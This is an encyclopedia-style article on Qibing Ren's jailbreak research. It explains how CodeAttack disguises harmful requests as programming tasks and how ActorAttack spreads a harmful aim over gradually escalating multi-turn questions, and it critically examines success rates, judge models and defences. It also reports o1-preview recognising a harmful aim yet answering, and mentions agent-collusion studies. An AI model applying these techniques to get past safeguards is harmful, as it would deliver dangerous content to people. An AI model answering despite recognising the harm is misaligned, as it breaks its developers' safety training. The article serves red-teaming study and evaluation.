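# Qibing Ren's research on code-based and multi-turn jailbreaks of language models

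## Qibing Ren and the claim that safety training does not carry over

Qibing Ren is an AI safety researcher and doctoral candidate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Ren is best known for work on jailbreaks, which are inputs, or series of inputs, that get a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. In the first of two main papers, *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) rewrote harmful requests as programming tasks. In the second, *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) spread a harmful aim over several ordinary-looking questions. Both papers argue that the jailbreaks work because developers teach models to refuse on a fairly narrow range of inputs, while the models can understand a much wider range.

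Ren and colleagues called the method in the second paper ActorAttack in an October 2024 preprint and ActorBreaker in the 2025 version. Some other researchers still use the older name.

### Career and authorship

Ren earned a bachelor's degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and stayed on for a doctorate under Lizhuang Ma. Ren's homepage also lists time at Shanghai AI Laboratory and at the research labs of Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax (a Chinese developer of large models). Jing Shao, a co-author of both jailbreak papers, is at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

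Ren's first papers, from 2022, mostly concern the robustness of image models, meaning how well a model's output holds up when someone deliberately alters the input. *Qibing Ren*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists work on matching corresponding points between pictures and on convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition. Robustness researchers typically find altered inputs that break a model, then train the model on such inputs until they stop working. Ren's jailbreak research follows the same pattern, most clearly in SafeMTData, the training set that Ren and colleagues built with their own attack.

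Ren worked on general model development at MiniMax. *MiniMax-M1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists Ren among the contributors to a large reasoning model, but the list is alphabetical and doesn't show what each person did.

Since mid-2025 Ren has also studied collusion among AI agents, in which several models work together toward a harmful end. Ren is first author of *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (July 2025) and of a paper on financial fraud, *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), and led the collusion section of a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). In that section, Ren's team concluded that more capable models are markedly better at malicious collaboration, and that testing one model at a time may miss the danger. They declined to set a risk threshold, arguing that the danger depends on people and society as well as on the models'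 capabilities. As in the jailbreak papers, the worry is that developers test a model under one set of conditions and then release it into others.

Ren appears to have still been at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2026. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Chua, Thai and colleagues, 2025), a study of using ethical dilemmas to jailbreak models, lists that affiliation for Ren and was published in the 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). This is decent but not conclusive evidence, because affiliations on papers can lag behind a move.

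The 2025 jailbreak paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at that year's ACL conference in Vienna. ACL's record of the paper confirms the award but doesn't include the "top 0.3%" given on Ren's homepage. ACL's author page for Ren lists CodeAttack in the 2024 *Findings*, a companion volume to the main proceedings.

Ren's views are publicly known mainly from co-authored papers and a few lines on Ren's homepage, which state the aim of training superintelligent AI that is both "smart" and "safe". The arguments credited to Ren also belong to the co-authors, including Chang Gao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, an equal first author on CodeAttack, and Hao Li and Dongrui Liu, whose names directly follow Ren's at the top of the ActorAttack author list.

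### Pre-training, safety training and distribution shift

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books, program code and writing in many languages. It learns French and Python without being taught them as subjects, because predicting text in them well requires knowing them. After pre-training alone, a model has no particular tendency to refuse anything.

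Safety training comes afterwards and uses far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example inputs paired with the answers they want, which are refusals when the request is harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and developers adjust the model toward the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces much of that human labour with a model's judgments, based on a written set of principles. Ren and colleagues point out in CodeAttack that these methods all focus on ordinary language. The harmful prompts in the training data are mostly ones people typed while trying to trick a model, and the answers are also prose.

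A model's training distribution is the mix of inputs it is trained on, some common and some rare. A distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the inputs the model receives later. Some shift is unavoidable, and it is often harmless. For example, a model that learned to refuse a request in one wording will usually refuse a close paraphrase. Safety generalization is the extent to which refusal learned on some inputs carries over to others with the same harmful aim. Ren's papers look for harmful inputs to which it does not carry over.

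### How researchers score a jailbreak

Researchers compare attacks by running them against a fixed list of harmful requests. The CodeAttack paper uses AdvBench, a list of 520 requests that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. The ActorAttack paper uses HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024 and which covers harms ranging from cybercrime to disinformation. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack obtains an answer judged harmful. An attack that draws harmful answers to 416 of AdvBench's 520 requests has a rate of 80 per cent.

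The success rate depends partly on how many attempts an attacker gets at each request, and CodeAttack compares methods that make anywhere from one attempt to 32. The rate also does not measure how much an answer would help someone who meant harm. Because the two papers use different lists of requests, a higher rate in one does not mean that its attack is stronger.

Reading thousands of answers by hand to decide which are harmful is slow, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that scores whether an answer is harmful. For CodeAttack, Ren and colleagues used GPT-4. They first extracted each answer from the code around it, so that GPT-4 would score only the content, and then compared its scores with the judgements of human raters. The raters' majority vote matched GPT-4's 95 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish an attack that works on 80 per cent of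 requests from one that works on 20 per cent, but not to settle which of two attacks is better when they are a few percentage points apart, particularly if the judge tends to err in one direction.

### Mismatched generalization and the cipher study

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why a model that refuses a request in plain English might answer the same request in another form. Ren and colleagues summarize both in CodeAttack. The first is competing objectives. A model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can create a situation in which it cannot do both, for instance by assigning it a role to play.

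Ren builds on the other explanation, mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities carry over to a new kind of input but its safety training does not. The standard example is Base64, a scheme for writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read Base64 in pre-training because the web contains plenty of it, but according to this explanation, safety training contains hardly any. Wei and colleagues found that requests in Base64 could get past safety training, and other researchers have found the same for languages that are rare in the training data.

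For the attack to work, an input must differ enough from the refusal training data to avoid a refusal, but the model must still be able to understand it. A model that cannot read Base64 will not refuse a request written in it, but it will not give a useful answer either. Better models may therefore be easier to attack in this way, since they can read more formats, unless their safety training expands to cover those formats as quickly.

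Yuan and colleagues (2024) expressed that idea in the title of their paper *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, the immediate predecessor of Ren's work. They used ciphers to converse with ChatGPT and GPT-4 in English and Chinese across 11 safety areas. In several of those areas, some ciphers got past GPT-4's safety training almost every time.

Their most surprising result is hard to explain by mismatched generalization. SelfCipher, a variant with no actual cipher, uses only role play and several unsafe examples in ordinary language, yet it beat the real ciphers in almost all cases. If safety training failed because prompts were far from ordinary language, SelfCipher should have done worst. Role play looks much more like a case of competing objectives. SelfCipher's success also depends heavily on the test. When Ren and colleagues ran it on AdvBench with one attempt per request, its success rate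 averaged 9 per cent over eight models.

Ren and colleagues had a different complaint about this line of work, that it stays within a "text environment". They suggest that although a cipher looks alien to a person, a model that reads it easily may process it much like the original sentence, because the two have similar meanings. They turned to code because it is further from the safety data yet very common in pre-training. This reasoning is only partly convincing. They designed their code prompts to keep the meaning of the original harmful request too, so similarity of meaning cannot explain the difference between ciphers and code. The task is a likelier explanation, since a model given half a program has to complete it, while its refusal training was mostly about replying to people.

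### The argument in four premises

Ren and colleagues do not set out their case as a numbered argument. A fair reconstruction from the two papers would be:

1. Pre-training covers far more kinds of input than safety training does.
2. Refusal that a model learns on one kind of input need not carry over to another.
3. Code, and ordinary questions related in meaning to a harmful request, are two kinds of input to which it does not carry over.
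4. So safety training must cover more kinds of input.

The section on CodeAttack tests the first two premises and the part of the third about code. The section on ActorAttack tests the part of the third about ordinary questions, and the section on SafeMTData tests the fourth.

Premise 1 is plausible but hard to verify for any particular model, because companies seldom publish their safety data. Ren and colleagues rely on developers' own accounts of their methods, all from 2024 or earlier. A developer could since have added a lot of code to its safety training without disclosing it.

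Premise 2 claims only that safety training can fail to carry over, so one clear case is enough to support it, and Base64 attacks are such a case. A rule for predicting when it fails would be much more useful. Ren and colleagues offer one in CodeAttack: the less an input resembles natural language, the weaker the safety generalization.

That rule is harder to apply to the 2025 paper, in which Ren and colleagues describe a natural distribution shift, their term for the move from an openly harmful request to ordinary-looking questions related to it in meaning. These questions are in natural language, so if they lie far from the safety data, they must differ from it in some other way, perhaps by lacking the blunt wording that harmful requests in the training data tend to have. Alternatively, each question may be harmless on its own, in which case a model that answers it has generalized correctly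 but failed to detect where the conversation is heading.

Ren's CodeAttack paper reports success rates of at least 80 per cent on all eight models, taking the best version of the attack for each. It also offers a rival explanation for why code attacks work. It hypothesizes that training on code leaves models with a bias toward completing the program, even at the expense of safety. That sounds more like competing objectives than a gap in the coverage of safety training. The two can both be true, but they suggest different repairs. More examples would fill a gap in coverage, whereas a bias toward finishing the program might persist in code tasks unlike the new examples.

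Premise 4 is the weakest step. It assumes that refusal learned on the added kinds of input will reach beyond them, which the other three premises do not establish and premise 2 makes doubtful. If refusal learned on prose need not carry over to code, then refusal learned on code need not carry over to whatever an attacker tries next, and developers would have to keep adding new kinds of data indefinitely. The two papers differ on this point. In CodeAttack, Ren and colleagues call for training methods that generalize to domains the training did not include. In the 2025 paper, they propose widening the training data to cover "a broader semantic space of toxic content", and they report that this made models more robust but somewhat less useful.

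The word "must" is also too strong, since a developer has other options, such as checking the model's output. Dangerous instructions are dangerous whether the request came as a sentence or as a program, so an output filter would not need to anticipate every form a request can take. It would still have to recognize harmful content inside code or split across several replies, so unfamiliar forms would remain a partial problem. But since this option exists, premises 1 to 3 could all be true and wider safety training might still not be the best response.

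## CodeAttack: harmful requests written as code

CodeAttack restates a harmful request as a programming task, so that a model completing the program also writes the harmful answer. Ren and colleagues chose code to test mismatched generalization because code is common in pre-training but, they argue, rare in safety training.

### Eight models and three versions of the attack

Ren and colleagues tested eight models, most of them from 2023: GPT-3.5, the June and November versions of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-2 and its lighter Claude Instant (which they call Claude-1), two sizes of Meta's Llama-2, and CodeLlama-70b, a Llama-2 model with extra training on code. They tried each AdvBench request once on each model, and GPT-4 judged the responses.

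The attack has three versions, each storing the request in a different data structure (a standard way to hold data in a program). The string version keeps the request as a whole sentence, the queue version breaks it up, and the stack version looks least like ordinary language.

| Model | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
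| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude-1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude-2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7b | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70b | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-70b | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

CodeAttack did much better than the five earlier attacks in the comparison, especially against Claude. None of the five succeeded on more than 4 per cent of requests to either Claude model, although most of them got several attempts at each request. The margin on GPT-4 was smaller. PAIR, which has one model repeatedly rewrite prompts to get past another, reached 54 per cent on the June version of GPT-4, well above the string and queue forms of CodeAttack.

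These figures depend on the judge. The 95 per cent agreement with human raters comes from a small check on 50 requests and three models, where agreement ranged from 95 to 98 per cent. The same scoring method did worse in a later test. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 330 answers that human raters had labelled, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge was right 75 per cent of the time, and only 46 per cent of the answers it marked as successful jailbreaks were successes according to the human labels. It counted about 115 successes, while the human raters counted 73. The test left out explicit refusals, which are easy to score, and GPT-4o-mini is a weaker judge than GPT-4, so the error in the CodeAttack results is probably much smaller. But those results likely also count too many successes.

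### The "more than 80%" claim

Ren and colleagues state in their abstract that CodeAttack gets past the safety guardrails of all the models "more than 80% of the time". This figure relies on taking the most successful version of the attack for each model: string for GPT-3.5 and Claude-1, queue for the two Llama-2 models, and stack for Claude-2 and both versions of GPT-4. String and queue work equally well against CodeLlama-70b. Even then, the success rate on the June version of GPT-4 is 80 per cent, not above it. The stack version reaches 80 per cent on six of the eight models, the queue version on five and the string version on three.

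The claim is fair enough as a description of how exposed these models were, since a real attacker could easily try all three versions. But it slightly overstates how well CodeAttack works in a single attempt, because choosing the best of three versions after seeing the results is a bit like having extra attempts. The choice of version matters most for the theory, which predicts which version should work best.

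### Does distance from natural language explain the results?

The predicted order of success, from lowest to highest, is string, queue, stack. Claude-2 fits it well, with rates of 24, 36 and 84 per cent. Llama-2-7b does not, because its rate rises from 33 per cent with string to 88 per cent with queue, then falls to 54 per cent with stack.

Ren and colleagues attributed the drop to weaker understanding of code. They looked at the answers and found that the smaller models struggled to work out the task in the stack version and tended to treat the first word of the request as the whole request. An answer to the wrong task is usually harmless, so the success rate drops even though the model is no safer. I see no reason to doubt this. Huang and colleagues later re-tested 11 jailbreak methods on Llama and GPT models and also found that smaller models sometimes looked safer only because they could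 not follow complicated prompts.

Llama-2-7b is one of five models that break this pattern. Success rises at every step only for the other three, Claude-2 and the two versions of GPT-4. Between queue and stack, the average for those three rises from 32 to 82 per cent, while the average for the other five falls from 90 to 75. The overall rise from 68 to 78 per cent therefore comes entirely from three models. Weaker understanding may well account for the fall in the other five, but almost any fall could be explained this way unless understanding is measured separately. Ren and colleagues could have measured it by giving the same models harmless requests in the stack version, but they report no such test.

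The string results also complicate the claim that safety training fails on code. Ren and colleagues conclude that a more powerful model is not necessarily safer. This is true of the stack version, where GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and both Claude models all gave harmful answers to between 80 and 84 per cent of requests. But the stronger models did far better with the string version, where the rate fell from 94 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 12 per cent for the November GPT-4, and from 89 per cent for Claude-1 to 24 per cent for Claude-2. The safety training of GPT-4 and Claude-2 therefore worked fairly well when the program contained a readable harmful sentence, and failed when the sentence was split up. All three versions are programs, which suggests that much of the attack's success came from disguising the request.

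The code itself still seems to contribute to the attack's success. On a subset of 50 requests, Ren and colleagues replaced parts of the program with written comments, which made the prompt more like prose. In one test, the attack's success rate fell from 92 to 42 per cent on Claude-1, from 24 to 10 per cent on Claude-2 and from 12 to 6 per cent on the November GPT-4. In a similar test, GPT-4 and Claude-2 often replaced the harmful task with a harmless one. For example, a request for an alarming fake news story produced a list of healthy eating habits.

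### Rare programming languages

Ren and colleagues also argue that safety training carries over less well to less popular programming languages. Their main example is Claude-2, whose attack success rate with the string version rose from 24 per cent in Python to 74 per cent in Go. But the rate was already 72 per cent in C++, which they class as a popular language, so nearly all of the rise came from leaving Python rather than from using a less popular language.

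The November GPT-4 fits the claim better, at 12 per cent in Python, 16 in C++ and 40 in Go. GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 were at 90 per cent or more in every language, so any difference would be hard to see. Only one of the four models clearly supports the claim, and the test used 50 requests. GPT-4 also translated the prompts between languages automatically, so they may have differed in other ways.

Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) found in *CodeMimicry* that a newer code-based attack on Llama 3.3 70B worked almost equally well across programming languages. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time in Python, Julia and Java and 96 per cent in Go. With rates that close to 100 per cent, an effect of a language's rarity could easily be missed, so this is weak evidence against the claim.

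### A bias toward finishing the program

To test their other explanation, a bias toward completing programs, Ren and colleagues put a harmless sorting routine in front of the attack prompt. Across 50 requests, success rose from 32 to 42 per cent on the November GPT-4 and from 36 to 54 per cent on Claude-2. Putting the same routine in front of a plainly worded harmful request left success at zero on both models.

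The result is consistent with a completion bias, but other explanations fit too. More code moves the prompt further from the safety training data, so a gap in that training's coverage would produce the same rise. A longer prompt might also weaken refusal whatever the added text is, and the experiment did not compare the added code with harmless prose of similar length.

CodeLlama-70b offers another test, since it has had more code training than Llama-2-70b. With the string version, it gave harmful answers to 93 per cent of requests, against 40 per cent for Llama-2-70b. The gap shrinks to 3 points with the queue version and 12 with the stack version. The two models also went through different fine-tuning, so they differ in more than code training. CodeLlama still had some of its safety training, since SelfCipher, the role-play attack from the cipher study, succeeded on only 4 per cent of requests.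 On this evidence, a bias toward completion is only a reasonable guess.

### Filters and self-checks

Ren and colleagues tested five defences that require no retraining against the stack version of CodeAttack on five models. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks answers for harmful content, lowered the attack's success rate by at most 8 percentage points. Having GPT-4 paraphrase the prompt first lowered it by at most 12 points. The other three defences were variants of SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to a prompt and checks how the answers change. They lowered the success rate by 4 points or less on every model except GPT-4.

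The defenses SmoothLLM and paraphrasing work best against attacks that rely on odd strings of characters, because small changes to the strings stop those attacks from working. A CodeAttack prompt is a coherent task, so it still works after such changes.

On the November GPT-4, the SmoothLLM variants cut CodeAttack's success rate from 86 per cent to between 34 and 52 per cent. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to SmoothLLM's method of looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", which GPT-4 tended to include even in harmful answers. The defence would therefore do little for a model that leaves out such disclaimers.

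Asking models to check their own answers was more promising. GPT-3.5 flagged 40 per cent of its answers as harmful when given them as code. When Ren and colleagues first extracted the ordinary text, it flagged 84 per cent, the same share as the GPT-4 judge. Claude-2's share rose from 68 to 84 per cent. An output filter may therefore need to extract the text from the code before checking it for harm. But Llama-2-70b flagged only 40 per cent of its extracted answers, while the judge found 74 per cent harmful. CodeLlama-70b flagged nearly everything in code form because the programs contained sensitive words, so a filter like that would block a lot of legitimate programming.

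### Newer models

CodeAttack is much less effective against recent models. In the ActorAttack paper, Ren and colleagues tested it on HarmBench as a comparison method, and it succeeded on 70.5 per cent of requests to GPT-4o, 39.5 per cent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2 per cent to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The o1-preview result is little evidence about code in particular, because five of the other single-message attacks tested scored zero on that model.

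Liang and colleagues re-ran CodeAttack on AdvBench requests in 2026. The attack's success rate was 62 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B, 20 per cent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6 per cent on the chat version of GPT-5 and 4 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.

The exact size of the decline is uncertain. Liang and colleagues measured a success rate of 36 per cent on GPT-4o, about half of what Ren and colleagues had found, and the difference could come from the requests, the judge or the way each team ran the attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much scoring can change the results. In their tests of other attacks, translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96 per cent of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but only 2.7 per cent when a judge model also scored how specific and convincing the answer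 was. Still, scoring alone probably doesn't explain a fall from at least 80 per cent on GPT-4 and Claude-2 to 6 per cent on GPT-5 chat and 4 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.

The reason for this fall is harder to establish. Ren and colleagues published their code in 2024, so developers could have trained on CodeAttack prompts. Developers may also have added filters, which an outside tester cannot easily tell apart from the model's own refusals. Safety training may also have become broader, since scores for withstanding requests in cipher rise from 65 out of 100 for GPT-4o to 97 for GPT-5 in *aiXamine* (2026). Progress varies between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across many requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

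### Other tests of code inputs

A model that resists CodeAttack may still handle other harmful code requests badly. In *Probing AI Safety with Source Code*, Narayan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test in which the requests were not disguised. They asked seven models to make 2,000 snippets of text more toxic, first in plain words and then in very simple code with the same meaning. An automatic scorer then rated the most toxic of five answers to each.

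GPT-4 Turbo produced toxic text for none of the snippets when they were written in plain words and for 62 per cent when they were written as code. This is probably the cleanest evidence that the form of a request can weaken refusal by itself. The results for the other models are less clear. DeepSeek R1 rose from 84 to 99.5 per cent, so it showed little resistance even to plain words, and Llama 3 8B fell from 13 to 9 per cent on the first pass. Narayan and colleagues measured insults and profanity, not dangerous instructions, and a model's refusal rates might well differ between the two.

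*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 11 kinds of single-message attack. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11 per cent without an attack to 19 per cent with one. A category called "wrappers and schemas" was among the most effective, but the researchers keep the specific attacks secret, so it is unclear how much of that category involved code.

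Liang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models are still vulnerable to harmful requests written as code. They re-ran CodeAttack on eight models, including GPT-5 chat and Claude Sonnet 4, and their own code-based attack succeeded on at least 90 per cent of requests to each model. Their attack allows up to five attempts per request, but the first attempt succeeded about 75 per cent of the time on average. CodeChameleon, an older code-based method, reached 94 per cent on GPT-5 chat and 70 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4. Those two models had almost completely stopped answering CodeAttack prompts, but they still answered harmful requests coded in other ways.

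## ActorAttack: harmful aims spread over ordinary questions

In ActorAttack, the attacker uses a second language model to pick a person, work or institution connected with a harmful subject. The second model then asks the target model about that person, work or institution, and gradually moves the conversation towards the harmful subject. Most of the questions could come from a curious student. CodeAttack had shown that refusal can fail on strange-looking inputs, and ActorAttack extends the test to ordinary questions that contain no code or cipher.

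### Actors and the debt to Latour

The word "actor" comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. In actor-network theory, everything exists in a network of relationships, and books or institutions can influence events just as people can. In *Derail Yourself*, the first version of the paper, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) put the harmful subject at the centre of such a network. They sorted the actors around it into six types, according to whether they create, carry out, spread, receive, enable or regulate the harm. Each type can include people, such as historical figures, and non-human actors, such as books or social movements.

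ActorAttack borrows fairly little from Latour. It uses a checklist drawn from his theory to make the attacking model search widely, and none of the experiments depends on whether he was right about society.

The checklist is meant to avoid a weakness of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that Russinovich and colleagues published in 2024. Crescendo also moves from harmless questions to harmful ones, but it relies on a fixed set of human-written examples, so its conversations tend to resemble one another. Ren and colleagues ran both methods three times on the same requests and measured how much the questions differed in meaning. ActorAttack's questions varied more on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

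### From hidden intent to natural distribution shift

In 2024, Ren and colleagues explained the attack as concealment. The attacker spreads a harmful aim over several questions, and the model does not refuse because no single question reveals the aim. The 2025 version kept the method but was retitled to reflect a new explanation, natural distribution shift, in which a model that has learned to refuse openly harmful requests does not refuse related questions that look ordinary.

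The new framing makes ActorAttack a second case of the argument in CodeAttack. But the argument can explain both attacks only if CodeAttack's rule about distance from natural language is replaced with one about distance from the safety training data, in any direction.

That rule is more plausible than the original one, though harder to test. Anyone can see that a program is unlike prose. But outsiders without access to the safety data usually judge an input to be far from that data because the model failed to refuse it, so it is circular to explain the failure by that distance.

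Ren and colleagues gave ActorAttack's questions to Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, two models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Both rated the questions as much less likely to be unsafe than the original harmful requests, and less likely than Crescendo's questions. This is rough, independent evidence that the questions lie outside the range that safety developers had in mind. But many of the questions are simply harmless, and a good classifier should give those low scores too.

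The concealment account better explains failures in conversations where every message is harmless on its own, because it attributes them to how the model judges the conversation as a whole. An account based on distribution shift has to specify where in the conversation the model should have started refusing. Anyone who wants to train on such conversations faces the same practical problem.

### Results on six models

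Ren and colleagues tested six models on HarmBench. ActorAttack was allowed three conversations for each harmful request, each about a different actor and up to five messages long, and the attack counted as successful if any of them worked. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table compares the results with those for CodeAttack in the same paper.

| Model | ActorAttack | CodeAttack |
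|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.5% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 70.5% |
| o1-preview | 60% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.5% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 46% |
| Llama-3-70B | 85.5% | 66% |
| Average | 77.7% | 48.5% |

Crescendo, an earlier multi-turn attack, averaged 49.3 per cent in the paper's table, though the paper's text gives 45. The best rival method, the single-message attack ReNeLLM, averaged 50.8 per cent. Crescendo therefore did no better on average than the best single-message attack, which hints that using several messages is not enough to explain ActorAttack's lead.

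On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 51 to 84.5 per cent as conversations grew to the full five messages. Adapting to the target's replies mattered less than conversation length. In the 2024 version, questions that the attacking model had written in advance succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time across five models, compared with 78.8 per cent for the full method. These questions were prepared without any contact with the target and worked on models from three companies, so the weakness was probably common. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data give similar answers, which would let an attacker predict a conversation fairly well.

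In the 2025 version, they also compared the judge's scores with human ones. Accepting only the top score is a strict rule, but it does not settle what counts as harmful. In some of the published successes, the model gives a historical account of the arguments that supporters of a harmful policy made. People could reasonably disagree about whether such an answer fulfils a request for propaganda.

### Recognizing the aim and answering anyway

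o1-preview resisted almost every single-message attack but gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of requests under ActorAttack. Ren and colleagues examined the reasoning the model produced before answering. In some cases, this reasoning included both the harmful aim and the need to follow safety policies, but the model still produced unsafe content.

In those cases, the model recognized the harmful aim but did not refuse. Neither of Ren and colleagues' two explanations fits this well, because the aim was not hidden from the model and its grasp of what is harmful had carried over to ordinary-looking questions. They suggest that the model's goals of being helpful and being safe conflicted. This is the competing-objectives explanation, which their distribution-shift argument otherwise leaves aside.

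It is unclear how common this was, because the 2024 version illustrates it with two conversations and gives no count. Ren and colleagues attribute o1-preview's better performance than GPT-4o to other cases, in which it recognized the aim and did refuse, so reasoning seems to have helped, though not reliably.

### Does ActorAttack beat Crescendo?

Two success rates changed a lot between versions of the paper. ActorAttack's rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 66.5 to 78.5 per cent, and Crescendo's on Llama-3-8B rose from 24 to 60 per cent. ActorAttack's average lead of 28 points over Crescendo is not very secure if Crescendo can gain 36 points on one model from one experiment to the next.

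In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison of five multi-turn attacks, testing them on 159 HarmBench requests under two budgets. The generous budget followed each method's original settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited budget allowed 10 exchanges and at most three retries per message, and the attacker could not start over after a failure.

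| Model | ActorAttack, generous | ActorAttack, limited | Crescendo, generous | Crescendo, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 31% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 15% | 24% | 25% |
| Llama-3-70B | 60% | 24% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52% | 25% | 61% | 58% |

ActorAttack lost more than half of its successes on every model when the budget shrank, while Crescendo barely changed. The limited budget is somewhat unfair to ActorAttack because it rules out trying several actors, which is much of the point of the method. A real attacker can easily open a new conversation, so the generous budget is the better measure of how vulnerable a model is, while the limited one better measures how effective each conversation is. But even with the generous budget, Crescendo did better on three of the four models, and ActorAttack did better only on GPT-5.

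ActorAttack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues rescored the generous-budget results, counting a success only when three judges agreed. ActorAttack's rate fell from 65 to 43 per cent on GPT-4o and from 35 to 26 per cent on GPT-5. Across the four models, it lost between about a quarter and two-fifths of its successes, while Crescendo lost roughly a tenth to a fifth. Both methods had originally used the same type of five-point judge, so ActorAttack's successes seem to have included a larger share of borderline answers than Crescendo's. However, under the three-judge rule, one overly strict judge could reject answers that are in fact harmful.

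With the limited budget and all three judges, ActorAttack succeeded on 11 to 20 per cent of requests, depending on the model, and Crescendo, which did better on all four models, succeeded on 18 to 67 per cent. The same controls also changed the ranking of the other methods. On GPT-4o, an attack called Chain of Attack ranked first by its own count, at 92.5 per cent, and Crescendo ranked fourth of five. Under the controls, Crescendo ranked first at 67 per cent and Chain of Attack fell to 45 per cent.

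Zhang and colleagues also cast some doubt on the value of planning for variety. They compared Crescendo's way of writing questions, run repeatedly with some randomness, with that of X-Teaming, which plans a different strategy for each run. The two eventually reached similar success rates. The test did not include ActorAttack, but it suggests that a list of actor types may help less than repeated attempts.

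The claim that ActorAttack is stronger than Crescendo is therefore doubtful. Both methods still worked on a large share of requests when the budget was generous, though, so it is much safer to conclude that models of that period often gave harmful answers in such conversations.

### Are multi-turn attacks a distinct weakness?

Researchers disagree about whether conversations expose weaknesses that single messages cannot reach or merely give an attacker more attempts. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out that if a researcher counts success at any point in a conversation, a five-message attack gets about five chances. It should therefore be compared with a single-message attack that also gets five attempts, and it has no advantage if it does worse. The paper proposes scoring only the final answer.

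A quick calculation shows how much this can matter. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86 per cent for an attack with five turns and 35 per cent for single-turn attempts. Five independent attempts, each with a 35 per cent chance, would succeed at least once about 88 per cent of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^5 \approx 0.88$$

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again. Five single messages would therefore probably fall short of 88 per cent, but repetition could still account for much of the gap.

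ActorAttack is less open to this objection than most methods. In the 2024 version, the judge decides success on the last answer in each conversation, so earlier messages do not count as separate chances. The three conversations per request do count as separate chances, and so do the extra attempts after a refusal. Ren and colleagues also report that most individual conversations earned the top score, so the method did not rely on a single lucky conversation out of the three.

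The most direct evidence that multi-turn attacks work better than single messages comes from Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), whose *MultiBreak* collects 10,389 multi-turn attack prompts. They tested single-message and multi-turn prompts on the same harmful aims, with one attempt each. The multi-turn prompts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of messages. In the categories of harm where single messages had been least successful, six-message conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 per cent.

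That comparison removes the extra attempts but has its own biases. Song and colleagues built their collection by keeping prompts that had already worked on a set of models, which favours multi-turn prompts. Choosing the categories where single messages did worst also makes a large gain more likely. Their judge models also gave very different results for some models. For a small DeepSeek model, the success rate of the multi-turn prompts was 83 per cent according to Llama Guard and 27 per cent according to GPT-4o-mini.

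*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier result that looks even stronger. People attacking defended models over several messages succeeded on more than 70 per cent of HarmBench requests, whereas the defences' developers had reported single-digit success rates for automated single-message attacks. But the two kinds of attack differed in who carried them out as well as in the number of messages, and skilled people might have done well with single messages too.

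Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested whether multi-turn attacks succeed because of their gradual build-up, in which case shortened attacks should fail. They took successful conversations from X-Teaming and another multi-turn attack, TROJail, removed the earliest messages, and sent the rest to the target model in a new conversation. In more than half of the successful two-message attacks, the final message alone was enough. Longer attacks needed about half of their messages on average.

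Many of these attacks therefore seem to be partly a search for an effective message, which the early conversation helps the attacker find. But half of the messages in longer attacks were still needed, so the build-up also seems to help the attacks succeed. Wei and colleagues did not run this test on ActorAttack. Its questions may depend more on earlier messages, because the attacker uses each one to get more detail about an actor already introduced in the conversation.

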